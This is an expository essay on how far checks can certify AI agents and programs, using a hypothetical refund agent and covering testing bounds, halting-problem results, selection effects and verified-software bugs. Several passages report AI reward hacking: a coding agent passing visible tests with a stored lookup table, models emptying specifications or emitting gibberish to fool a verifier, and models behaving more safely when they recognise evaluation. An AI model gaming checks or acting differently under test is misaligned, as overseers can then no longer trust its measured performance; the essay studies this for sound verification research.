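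We can also build an agent that defeats a particular randomised checker. The agent calculates the probability that the checker will accept it, then pays $200 on every claim if that probability is at least 50%, and nothing otherwise. The checker is wrong about this agent at least half the time. If it accepts the agent in 90% of runs, a majority vote over 101 runs makes the mistake almost certain. Repeating a check reduces the error only on programs that the check already gets right more than half the time.

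### Testing one agent on random claims

The retailer can instead give up on judging every program and estimate how often one agent overpays. If the agent overpays on a fraction p of claims, the probability that n independent test claims all come out clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn).

This is below 5% when pn is more than ln 20, or about 3. So after n clean tests, the retailer can rule out any overpayment rate above 3/n with 95% confidence. For 3,000 tests, that limit is 0.001. At 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n. If one of the 3,000 claims had led to an overpayment, the 95% limit would be about 0.0016.

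The bound doesn't depend on the agent's code, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle here. It also doesn't depend on the number of possible claims. Agarwal showed that a tester who must never be wrong can't distinguish payment thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 without sending a claim whose score lies between them. But 2% of all scores lie in that range, so a tester who draws 150 claims at random has a 95% chance of including at least one in that range.

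The 95% describes the test rather than the agent, and means that an agent with an overpayment rate of 0.001 or more would pass at most 5% of the time. The bound covers only what the retailer observed, so it does not rule out overpayments six weeks after the test ends.

The main assumption is that the test claims are independent draws from the claims the agent will receive in deployment. If 30 customers filed 100 nearly identical claims each, the retailer has closer to 30 tests than 3,000, and 30 clean tests support a limit no lower than 10%. Claims may also change at Christmas or once customers hear about the blue teapot, and tests on old records can't establish a limit on how often that happens, however many are run.

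The refund agent may also treat tests differently from real claims. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites an experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. This suggests that a model's awareness of being evaluated can inflate its measured safety. If the agent can recognise test claims, 3,000 tests without an overpayment give an upper bound on its overpayment rate only for claims it takes to be tests.

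### Programs drawn at random

A coding assistant might submit any program, so the retailer could settle for a checker that is right about almost all of them. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) show in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* that such a checker exists for the halting problem on one kind of Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that, in this case, moves one cell at a time along a tape of 0s and 1s. Each machine has n states, and its program specifies, for each state and each symbol it might read, which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and whether to enter another state or halt. The tape has a left end, and a machine that moves left from the first cell falls off and stops working.

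One checker runs an n-state Turing machine for up to n steps. If the machine halts or falls off the end of its tape before it returns to an earlier state, the checker can determine whether it halts. As n grows, the share of n-state machines for which the checker can do this approaches 100%.

This works because a random machine with very many states almost always enters a new state at each early step. The instructions for a new state haven't affected anything so far, so they are equally likely to send the machine left or right. The machine therefore moves as if it tossed a coin before every step, and a theorem by George Pólya implies that it will eventually reach the edge with probability 1. Half of all machines fall off on their first step. Among very large machines, about 69% fall off within five steps, but it takes more than 6,000 steps to reach 99%.

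The checker succeeds because nearly every random machine runs off the end of its tape before it does any complex computation. This argument fails if the tape is endless in both directions, and Hamkins and Miasnikov leave open whether the result still holds in that case. For every version of the Turing machine, they show only that a checker can judge about 13.5% of machines, which are the ones with no instruction to halt.

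In *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, Valmari (2013) calls this kind of success "an anomaly stealing the result". He invents a language called SpaciousC++, in which a program runs as ordinary C++ if the first half of its text consists of spaces, and otherwise halts immediately. Anyone can translate a C++ program into SpaciousC++ by adding spaces. A checker that only looks for the spaces is right about nearly all SpaciousC++ programs, but it can't judge any program someone would want to run.

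In other languages, the difficult programs are common. The halting-problem proof uses a program that calls the checker and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker fails on this program and on every other program that halts on exactly the same inputs. Valmari shows that if such programs make up a fixed share of the programs of every large size, the checker fails on at least that share. He couldn't establish whether C++ is such a language. *Generically undecidable and hard problems* (Rybalov, 2024) describes a similar technique, cloning, for constructing problems that are undecidable on almost all inputs.

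A small change to the Turing machines reverses the result. *On the Generic Undecidability of the Halting Problem for Normalized Turing Machines* (Rybalov, 2017) excludes machines that mention high-numbered states near the beginning of their programs. Every Turing machine has an equivalent that meets this condition, but no checker can decide halting for almost all of the remaining machines, whichever kind of tape they use. Rybalov had already proved in 2007 that the share of machines a checker leaves undecided can't shrink exponentially fast as machines get larger, even in Hamkins and Miasnikov's version. *Generic complexity of undecidable problems* (Myasnikov and Rybalov, 2008) extended the 2007 result to an analogue of Rice's theorem.

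Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) prove a more general limit in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*. It applies to languages in which any output has a program at most a fixed number of bits longer than its shortest program in any other language. In such a language, for large enough n, every checker fails on more than some fixed share of the programs of up to n bits.

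The proof uses the number H of programs of up to n bits that halt. Given H, one can run all programs of up to n bits in parallel until H of them have halted, then write down a text that none of them produced. If H had a description much shorter than n bits, this procedure would be a program of fewer than n bits that produces the text, which is a contradiction. Describing H therefore takes about n bits. Suppose a checker failed on only one program in 2ᵈ. Counting the programs it judges to halt would give H approximately, and a correction of about n − d bits would give H exactly. If d is large, that description is too short, so the checker's failure rate can't be that low.

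The same limit applies to randomised checkers. The proof doesn't give the size of the fixed share, which could be far below 0.001. Bienvenu and colleagues also show that, for any target failure rate above zero, some checker has a rate near or below the target at infinitely many program lengths.

Like simulations on random programs, these results settle little for the retailer, because a coding assistant doesn't draw its programs at random.

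### Degrees of belief

The agent that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture will either overpay one day or never overpay. Someone can still be 99.9% sure that it complies, and it is reasonable to let such beliefs guide decisions when there is no proof.

The 3/n rule can't justify the 99.9% figure because it requires a random sample, and the even numbers that computers have checked so far are the smallest ones. Pólya conjectured in 1919 that, for any number above 1, at least half of the whole numbers up to it have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors. The first exception is 906,150,257, so a computer that stopped at 900 million would have found no exception.

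In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm called a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it finds proofs. They proved that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money against its odds while risking only a limited amount. The algorithm can therefore learn to assign high probabilities to the true statements in a pattern long before it proves them.

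This guarantee concerns the long run and gives no date by which the probability of "this agent never overpays" will be accurate. If the agent complies but no proof exists, the probability never approaches 100%. Ignoring a few awkward statements wouldn't remove such cases. *Generic Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (Rybalov, 2017) shows that arithmetic remains incomplete on any set that contains almost all of its statements.

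Rice's theorem applies again once the retailer acts on the probabilities. If the retailer requests a probability after a fixed amount of computation and accepts every agent that scores at least 50%, it has a universal check that always reaches a verdict. An agent can then request its own probability of complying and pay $200 if the answer is 50% or more. The same construction works for any other cutoff.

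Probabilities can still be well calibrated, meaning that 99.9% of the statements given a probability of 99.9% are true. But this holds only on average over all such statements. If the retailer picks the agent its customers like best, calibration over the whole group gives little assurance about that agent.

### What selection does to a small failure rate

AI developers often generate several outputs and keep the one that scores highest. Suppose the refund agent drafts N decisions on each claim, and a second model chooses the draft that it expects to please the customer most. Tests on 3,000 single drafts have shown that a draft overpays with a probability of at most 0.001. If the drafts are independent and the second model always prefers an overpayment, the chosen decision overpays whenever at least one draft does. The probability of that can be as high as

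1 − (0.999)ᴺ.

| Drafts per claim (N) | Chance that the chosen decision overpays | Clean single drafts needed to restore 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 10 | 1% | 30,000 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3 million |

The last column follows from the 3/n rule. The chosen decision is at most N times as likely to overpay as a single draft, so the rate for single drafts has to be about 0.001/N. Showing this takes 3,000 × N tests with no overpayments.

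The percentages in the table are upper limits. If the second model ignores overpayments, the rate stays at 0.1%, and if it penalises them, the rate falls. The rate also depends on how the failures are spread over claims. Suppose every draft for one claim in 1,000 overpays, and no draft for any other claim does. The chosen decision then overpays on one claim in 1,000, whatever the value of N. A retailer that has measured only the overall rate for single drafts can't tell which of these cases it is in.

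Choosing among whole agents needs fewer extra tests. Suppose the retailer tests 1,000 agents on 3,000 random claims each, and every agent overpays on one claim in 1,000. About 50 will pass with no overpayments, and the retailer will pick its favourite from those. To keep the chance that any of N such agents passes below 5%, each agent needs about ln(20N)/0.001 tests. For 1,000 agents this is about 9,900 tests each, only 3.3 times as many as for one agent. Extra tests work so well here because they are run on the same agents that the retailer will choose from.

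### Testing after selection

The retailer can apply the same idea to drafts by testing the chosen decisions. With 100 drafts per claim, it runs the whole procedure on 3,000 random claims. This takes 300,000 drafts, as in the table, but somebody has to examine only the 3,000 chosen decisions. If none is an overpayment, the failure rate of chosen decisions is at most 0.001 with 95% confidence, regardless of how the second model chooses or how the drafts are related. The retailer must repeat the test if it changes either model or the number of drafts. If it keeps making changes until a version passes, it is selecting again, this time among versions, and needs more tests.

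Weaker selection also helps. A quantilizer could pick at random from the ten highest-scoring drafts out of 100. On average, 100 drafts contain 0.1 overpayments, and each has at most a one in ten chance of being picked, so the chosen decision overpays at most 1% of the time instead of 9.5%. However, customers will usually be a little less pleased.

A more general approach is to limit how far deployment can differ from the test. If nothing becomes more than k times as likely in deployment as in the test, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of k. For example, if no kind of claim becomes more than five times as common, a failure rate of 0.001 rises to at most 0.005. This could cover a busy Christmas, but not a fraudster who files the blue-teapot claim every day, because that claim may have been millions of times rarer in the test.

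### Is one failure in a billion the right target?

A few thousand tests are of little use for checking that a system fails at most once in a billion decisions. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that society will demand roughly this failure rate (10⁻⁹) from high-impact AI systems, because more capable systems can do more harm and people will tolerate fewer failures. He adds that verifying such a low rate is computationally intractable.

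Tolerating fewer failures when each does more harm is sensible, but Yao asserts the figure of 10⁻⁹ without deriving it. He calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second would then fail catastrophically every 11.6 days. The calculation is correct, but nobody would accept 31 catastrophes a year, so 10⁻⁹ is far too lenient for that system. It is also far too strict for the refund agent, which would overpay about once in 50,000 years. People accept the risk of commercial aviation, which Yao himself credits with only about six nines of safety, or one failure in a million. No single figure suits every system, because a tolerable rate depends on how many decisions the system makes and how much harm each failure does.

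A more serious problem with the claim of intractability is that its proof covers only small error tolerances. Yao proves that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as checking that a logical formula is true for every setting of its variables. His proof turns a formula with m variables into a policy with m-bit inputs that is unsafe exactly when the formula is false for some setting. An unsafe policy fails on at least one of its 2ᵐ inputs, so the proof covers only tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, as Yao acknowledges in the appendix.

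Yao's proof covers only tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the input length in bits, so the range it covers shrinks as inputs get longer. It covers a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ only for inputs of at most 29 bits, and a computer that checks a billion inputs per second can try all of those in about half a second. For a 160-bit claim, it covers only tolerances below 7 × 10⁻⁴⁹. This pattern is the opposite of the one Yao describes, in which a tolerance such as 10⁻⁹ is intractable for any sufficiently complex system.

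For longer inputs, developers can test a random sample. Three billion tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹, and Yao's hypothetical system makes that many decisions in 35 days. The developer would need a way to recognise catastrophic decisions, and the tests would have to resemble deployment. If the system also chose among 1,000 drafts and the developer tested only single drafts, the worst case would require three trillion tests, which would take 95 years at the same speed. It can still be very hard to decide exactly whether a rate close to 10⁻⁹ is above or below it, but developers can avoid this problem by requiring a margin.

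Yao also claims that the safe weight settings of a neural network have measure zero, so random weights would have no chance of producing a safe network. The refund agent is a counterexample. If a network pays about $50 on every claim it can receive, its payments stay below $100 under small changes to its weights, so a whole region of settings is safe. In Yao's experiment, 0.372% of 50,000 random linear policies met a hazard limit of 1%.

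His objection to relying on average cases is stronger. He argues that a capable system with the wrong objective will look for rare inputs that serve its objective, so its failures won't resemble random draws. This would undermine the 3/n rule at any tolerance.

### Answers that come with proofs

Selection can multiply a failure rate because some wrong answers pass the check. A check on individual answers can avoid this if each answer comes with a proof. In 2024, Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proposed self-proving models, which learn to give an answer and then prove to a fixed verifier that the answer is correct.

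One of their examples is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose the model answers 53 for 212 and 159. It can supply three equations as proof:

- 212 = 4 × 53
- 159 = 3 × 53
- 53 = 212 − 159

The first two show that 53 divides both numbers. The third shows that any number that divides both also divides 53, so no common divisor is larger than 53. As with proof-carrying code, the verifier only has to check the arithmetic.

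A self-proving model comes with two guarantees. The first is how often the model finds a correct answer and proves it, averaged over some distribution of inputs, so this rate can fall when the inputs change. The second is the verifier's protection against wrong answers, which holds for every input and every model. If the verifier chooses its questions at random, it may accept a wrong answer, but the chance of that depends on those random choices and not on how the model arrived at the answer.

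This makes selection much less dangerous. Suppose each round of fresh questions catches a wrong answer at least half the time. The chance that a wrong answer survives 40 rounds is then at most one in a trillion. If the model submits 1,000 answers, the chance that any wrong one survives is at most one in a billion. Ten more rounds bring that back to one in a trillion, whereas with testing, restoring the failure rate of single drafts took 1,000 times as many tests.

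None of this contradicts Proposition 1, because the verifier checks one answer with the help of a proof and may reject correct answers that the model can't prove. The retailer would lose more if it wanted proofs about updates to the whole agent. Moser and colleagues show that, for their score, a gate that accepts only proved improvements must reject infinitely many real ones.

A refund agent could prove that it added up a customer's receipts correctly and that the payment follows the written policy, but not that the receipts are genuine or that the customer is honest. The retailer would have to judge those two questions from evidence, so the 3/n rule and its assumption about the incoming claims would still apply to them.

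## Simulations and controlled experiments

The theorems don't establish how often ordinary searches find a check's errors. Researchers have measured this under controlled conditions for random programs and for language models that write code.

### Random programs and programs that fool a check

Pérez-Acle simulated random programs to measure how often a program first breaks a rule after a timed test has ended. Each program is a list of instructions for a simple machine with three registers that hold whole numbers. An instruction can, for example, load a constant from 0 to 7, add 1, jump to another line, stop, or perform the one forbidden action. He drew 200,000 programs at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, 2.2 million in all. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and accepted it if it had done nothing forbidden by then.

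Of the programs, 1.6% ever broke the rule, and at least half of those did so by their sixth step. Among rule-breaking programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9%, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across all program lengths, a 64-step test missed two rule-breaking programs and a 128-step test missed none.

There were about 35,000 violators, so the 3/n rule suggests that fewer than 1 in 12,000 would escape the 128-step test. But this estimate covers only programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle could establish. He labelled a program if it stopped, provably entered a cycle, or was safe for an obvious reason, such as containing no forbidden instruction. The error counts exclude all other programs, including any that break the rule extremely late.

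He also built self-referential programs, which do the opposite of what a check predicts, to defeat eight checks, and he tested each check at eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The check that ran the program for the whole time limit was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time. One of the seven ran the program for half the limit and accepted it because it had not yet broken the rule, but the program broke it three steps later.

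Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical". But his count of wrong verdicts includes harmless ones. One of the seven checks rejects everything, so all its errors are false rejections. Another flips a coin. It probably failed every time only because the simulation used a fixed random seed, which let the program predict the flips. With fresh flips, it would have been right about half the time.

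Programs from a coding assistant differ from random programs in two relevant ways. A random program with three registers and no constant above 7 will rarely count to a million, but a refund agent can delay a violation for six weeks with one line that reads the date. Training against a test also removes only the violations that the test catches, so late violations make up a larger share of those that remain.

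The confidentiality test compares what a program has published after the same number of steps with each of two secrets. It wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on their length, and running the test longer did not change this share. Every program wrongly rejected in the longer runs publishes the same endless sequence with both secrets, but at different speeds, so one log is always ahead of the other. A test could ignore the extra entries in the longer log, but it would then accept a refund agent whose log stops when the customer is on the fraud list.

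Pérez-Acle also measured how many safe machines a simple sound check rejects. He listed every possible machine with three, four or five states and accepted only those that contain no forbidden action. This rule accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five, because larger machines have more room for a forbidden action that they never reach. A coding assistant could often avoid such a rejection by deleting the unreachable instruction.

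### A small network that may have broken its rule

Agarwal tested a range analysis on a trained network with two inputs, 32 hidden ReLU units and one output. The rule required the output to be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The network was right on 95% of a grid of test points. Agarwal then ran the analysis on ten nested squares, covering from 4% to 100% of the region where the rule applies. It certified the squares that covered up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive for those that covered 64% or more. For the whole region, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002.

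Agarwal presents this as a sound, fast verifier failing to be complete. But failure to certify the network is a false rejection only if the network satisfies the rule, and 95% accuracy doesn't establish that. Training used points from both inside and outside the region, so the grid probably covered both. If any of the errors were inside, the network violated the rule and it was correct not to certify it. The network's output changes continuously and has to cross 0.5 somewhere near the edge of the region, so it could easily cross slightly inside.

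Splitting the inputs into linear regions, as for network 2, could have settled this. The 32 hidden units create at most 529 regions, and the lowest output must be at a corner of one of them. A computer could evaluate all the corners almost instantly.

The 49% figure isn't a limit of range analysis either, because Agarwal's experiment gave the analysis each square as a single box. Splitting the region into smaller boxes, as branch and bound does, would certify more of it if the network obeys the rule there. The experiment shows that one rough analysis became inconclusive on a large box, but it didn't measure the rate of false rejections.

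### When the specification asks for too little

When a verified program does the wrong thing, the fault may lie in the check or in the specification. In experiments on verified code, most failures seem to come from the specification.

These experiments often use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, or Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. A programmer writes a precondition, which defines what inputs the program may receive, and a postcondition, which defines what must be true of the output. For a refund agent that pays each claim once, the postcondition could be "the payment is at most $100".

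When people write the specification, a model can't weaken it to make its task easier. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models 12,504 specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. When a model fails at such a task, the retailer usually loses time because it gets no verified program.

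The risk changes when the model also writes the specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out that the proof then covers only the properties the model specified. For example, a refund agent could come with a valid proof that every payment is a number but no proof that the amount is correct.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, measured how good such promises are. Five models wrote specifications and proofs for 762 small programming tasks, and Verus accepted 7,081 of the results that the study could assess. The researchers applied three further checks:

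- A proof attempt looked for empty specifications, which allow no input or accept every output. It found 104, or 1.5%.
- Test cases with known right and wrong outputs exposed a problem in 23.6%.
- A logical comparison with a reference specification failed for 53%.

Only 42.3% passed all three. The rest weren't necessarily wrong, because a comparison may fail just because the prover couldn't find a proof. There was firmer evidence against about 24% of the accepted results, either a counterexample or a proof that the specification was empty. Some of these specifications were too strict rather than too weak. The reference can also be wrong. Eleven accepted specifications for finding the smallest number in a list required the answer to be in the list, a requirement that was missing from the reference.

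One of the weak specifications was for a program that returns the shortest list in a collection. It required the answer to have the right length but not to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9]. Test cases often catch such gaps, but not always. When Wang and colleagues deliberately weakened 415 postconditions, their tests caught 334 of them.

Choosing a method by its acceptance rate can lead to worse specifications. With GPT-4o, Verus accepted 77.0% of results from the AutoVerus method and 73.4% from StarVerus. But 12.6% of the AutoVerus postconditions were empty, meaning they were true of every possible output, compared with 0.4% for StarVerus. Each method had one attempt per task, so the small difference in acceptance might change in another run, but the difference in empty postconditions is much larger.

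Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, found a more extreme case. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method that writes Dafny programs and translates them into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts at a standard set of coding tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved some basic facts about them, such as that they finish, but not that they give the right answer.

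This figure is weak evidence of how often models evade a check, because the example in the prompt also lacked a postcondition and the model followed it. Most of the programs also appeared correct, since 92.6% of all attempts passed the ordinary tests and 77.4% passed a tougher set. The 99.1% verification rate is not the share of programs proved correct.

Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires a postcondition that refers to a separately written specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set of tasks, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but errors in the tests or in translating Dafny into Rust could explain some of the failures. On the second set, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 also passed further checks, which tested, among other things, whether the specification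 accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. So a specification can be poor even when the program is good, and the proof would not then protect the retailer if a later version of the program got worse.

### Visible and hidden tests

Most developers check code with tests rather than proofs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system. Each task has a written specification, visible tests that the agent can run without limit, and hidden tests. For a database, the visible tests check separately that the program can join tables, group rows and filter groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The specification already demands such combinations, so when a program passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, the visible tests have missed a violation of the specification.

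The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the average gap between the two was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search method. The worst gaps were on the largest tasks. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program (the abstract gives 28), although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

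Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap", but an agent can have a gap without exploiting anything. The hidden tests are harder, so an agent that tries to build the whole database but fails at the difficult parts will also do worse on them. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits this explanation. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude had built under human supervision using a different set of tests. Although nobody had optimised the compiler against SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. This was mostly because it accepted invalid programs.

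Adding harder visible tests helps distinguish the two explanations. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 when the agent could see tests that combined features, so it had been able to do better but the original visible tests hadn't required it to. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. Zhao and colleagues think some of those combinations were too difficult for the agents.

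Few deliberate exploits were found, but one shows how selection can reach the error set. On the compiler task, OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" then looked up the answers, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program kept the candidate with the best visible score, which was the table.

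Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it. In an earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents tried to speed up 43 small routines for graphics processors. The visible score measured how fast the routine ran alone, and the hidden score measured how fast a whole model trained when using it. The share of tasks with a better visible score exceeded the share with a better hidden score by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps of search and by 57.8 points after 100.

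Not all of that is exploitation either, because the study counts a routine as hacked if it runs faster alone but doesn't speed up training. A real improvement to a routine that takes up 1% of training time could easily be too small to distinguish from noise. The growing gap still matters to a developer who judges progress by the visible score, because much of the later improvement in that score didn't make training faster.

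### When training finds the errors

Training can exploit a check more thoroughly than a single search because it changes what the model tends to write. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, rewarded language models for writing Dafny programs that the verifier accepted. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the gain came from models exploiting weak specifications in the training tasks instead of solving the intended problems. The verifier correctly accepted those programs because they met the specifications as written.

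Tan then removed the weak tasks and trained again, letting the model revise its answers after feedback. The pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. We can't subtract one result from the other to measure how much of the first was exploitation, because both the tasks and the training method changed. But the second result shows that training against a verifier can still produce real gains when the specifications are better.

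If the model also writes the specification, training can push it towards writing an empty one. *SpecRL* (2026) explains that an empty specification that verifies can score higher than a meaningful one whose proof fails. It therefore gives no reward for specifications such as "true", which every output satisfies. A model could evade a filter that looks only for that word by writing "the payment is at most $100 or more than $100". A prover would catch this example, but no procedure can catch every specification that is always true.

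A check that is itself a language model can be fooled by meaningless output. *SpecRL* and Tan used formal verifiers, but *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) studied verifiers that compare a model's answer to a maths problem with the correct answer. One of these was a language model fine-tuned for the task. The model being trained learned to get past it by writing a single symbol such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish. A rule-based verifier showed no such failure, although it could still have errors that this training didn't find.

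Whether training finds an error depends partly on how easily the model can produce whatever triggers it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports what happened with three kinds of false acceptance:

| What triggers the false acceptance | Result of training |
|---|---|
| The word "python" | Correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6% |
| Opening with "Certainly" | Correct answers levelled off at 64.3% |
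| A trigger that works only half the time | The model didn't exploit it |

All three verifiers had errors, but only one led to near-total collapse. The unreliable trigger gave too little extra reward for the model to learn it. Chance also affected the outcome in another experiment in the review, where training collapsed in five of ten runs that differed only in their random starting point. A developer who ran it only once could have concluded either that the verifier was safe or that it was useless.

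These results suggest that no single percentage describes how often optimisation reaches the error set. The rate depends on the model, the check and the amount of search, all of which the researchers chose. A developer would have to measure it again for their particular system.

Repeating the measurement wouldn't determine the worst case. SpecBench averages 93 hidden tests per task. Even if those were sampled at random from real use, passing all of them would only rule out a failure rate above about 3%. The trigger experiments involve words that the model itself has to produce, whereas the blue-teapot agent's trigger comes from the customer.

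## Records of checks used in practice

Using checks in practice exposes faults that no experimenter thought to include, though the conditions are not controlled as they are in an experiment. Some of these faults are mismatches between the objective and the specification, and others are mismatches between the specification and the check. A proof that rests on a false assumption about the surrounding software is an example of the second kind, because the running system can violate the specification even though every step of the proof is valid.

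### Compilers and distributed systems

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. Its main stages have machine-checked proofs that they preserve the source program's behavior. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers with a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. A compiler whose output differed from the majority's was probably wrong.

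"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that found more than 325 bugs. Six were in the front end of the CompCert compiler, which reads the source code and had no proof, and they made CompCert silently produce wrong code. One of the six made it treat −1 as a huge positive number, so a comparison that should have been true came out false. The proofs' model of the PowerPC processor also omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The program that ran after CompCert caught the oversized numbers, so this omission produced no wrong code.

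Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's verified middle stages after about six years of processor time. This is good evidence that the proofs prevented a common kind of error. CompCert's main developer responded to reports of bugs elsewhere in the compiler by extending the proofs to part of the front end.

Distributed systems are also hard to get right, because their servers must agree even when messages get lost or a server crashes. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, 11 of them in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.

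| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting code, wrong results | 6 | A server applied an old update again when the network duplicated a message | Mostly specification and check |
| Connecting code, crash only | 5 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces | Objective and specification |
| Verification tools | 3 | The build tool reported success when the prover had crashed | Specification and check |
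| Specifications | 2 | A test for consistency repeated a condition that was already true | Objective and specification |

The five crash-only bugs were all in Verdi, whose proofs cover only safety properties. A crashed server gives no wrong answers, so it can satisfy a safety specification, just as a refund agent that never issues a refund follows the $100 rule.

One of the two specification bugs was in IronFleet. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of its code to switch off the part that ignores duplicate requests, and the server still passed verification. A refund service built this way could pay a customer twice if the network duplicated the request. IronFleet's developers replied that their understanding of the requirement didn't include handling each request exactly once, and that they had known about the omission. No verifier could have settled this disagreement, because it was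 about the objective itself.

Fonseca and colleagues also spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the servers reach agreement, and found none. In a sample of 555 bug reports from four mature unverified systems, 12 concerned the protocol. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the bug totals of the verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones have far more features and users. Among the verified systems they studied, IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts and no bugs in its connecting code.

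### Faults in verified software in 2026

AI models have since made proofs much easier to produce. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes AI agents that write specifications for existing software and prove them with almost no human labour. The agents produced more than 1,200 theorems across three codebases and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs are better evidence of usefulness than the number of theorems, because experiments have shown that specifications written by models can be very weak.

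In another project, ten AI agents wrote a version of the compression library zlib in Lean and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. In April 2026, the blogger behind kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* had a Claude agent attack this library, lean-zip, with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere:

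- The archive reader, which had no proofs, trusted the file size stated in a ZIP file. A 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.
- Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on, adds 24 bytes to a requested size before reserving memory. For the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and can read far more data into them.

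People want a tool that survives malicious files, but nobody had specified this for the archive reader, so its fault comes from a gap between objective and specification. The runtime's fault comes from a gap between specification and check, because a proof about a Lean program assumes the runtime works.

The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but the theorems aren't the only reason for it. The tests mainly checked for crashes and memory faults rather than wrong output, and Lean's language rules already prevent most memory faults. The round-trip theorem would also hold for two functions that left the data unchanged, so the project needs its theorems about the compression format to rule that out.

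On 22 July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for a fault in its kernel, the core that checks proofs. The fault let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. According to the release note, the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where there were already simpler ways to cheat, and the fault did not affect the recommended method for checking untrusted proofs.

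Three days later, somebody published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The security project Openwall (2026) reports that both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. On 28 July, a researcher traced the result to a kernel bug. A mathematician is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, but a model trained to produce accepted proofs might well learn to. A false lemma in an obscure project would also attract much less scrutiny than a disproof of a famous conjecture.

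In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* reported faults in libcrux, a cryptographic library that its maker, Cryspen, markets as formally verified. Symbolic Software had submitted four fixes in two days, some of them for security vulnerabilities. It works in the same field as Cryspen, so it has an interest in publicising these faults. We can't tell from the number of fixes whether any of the faults were in code that the proofs covered.

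CHERIoT's *I do not care about memory safety* (2025) points out that a single memory fault in the surrounding program can break the assumptions behind a verified library's proofs. In the refund agent, for example, a fault in the code that displays messages could reset a claim's running total to zero. The payment routine would then allow another $100, although its own instructions were correct.

### Tests that reject correct programs

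AI developers have often used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, to compare coding models. A model receives the existing code and a description of a problem, and has to fix the problem without seeing the tests. The description acts as a rough specification, and the tests check the model's fix.

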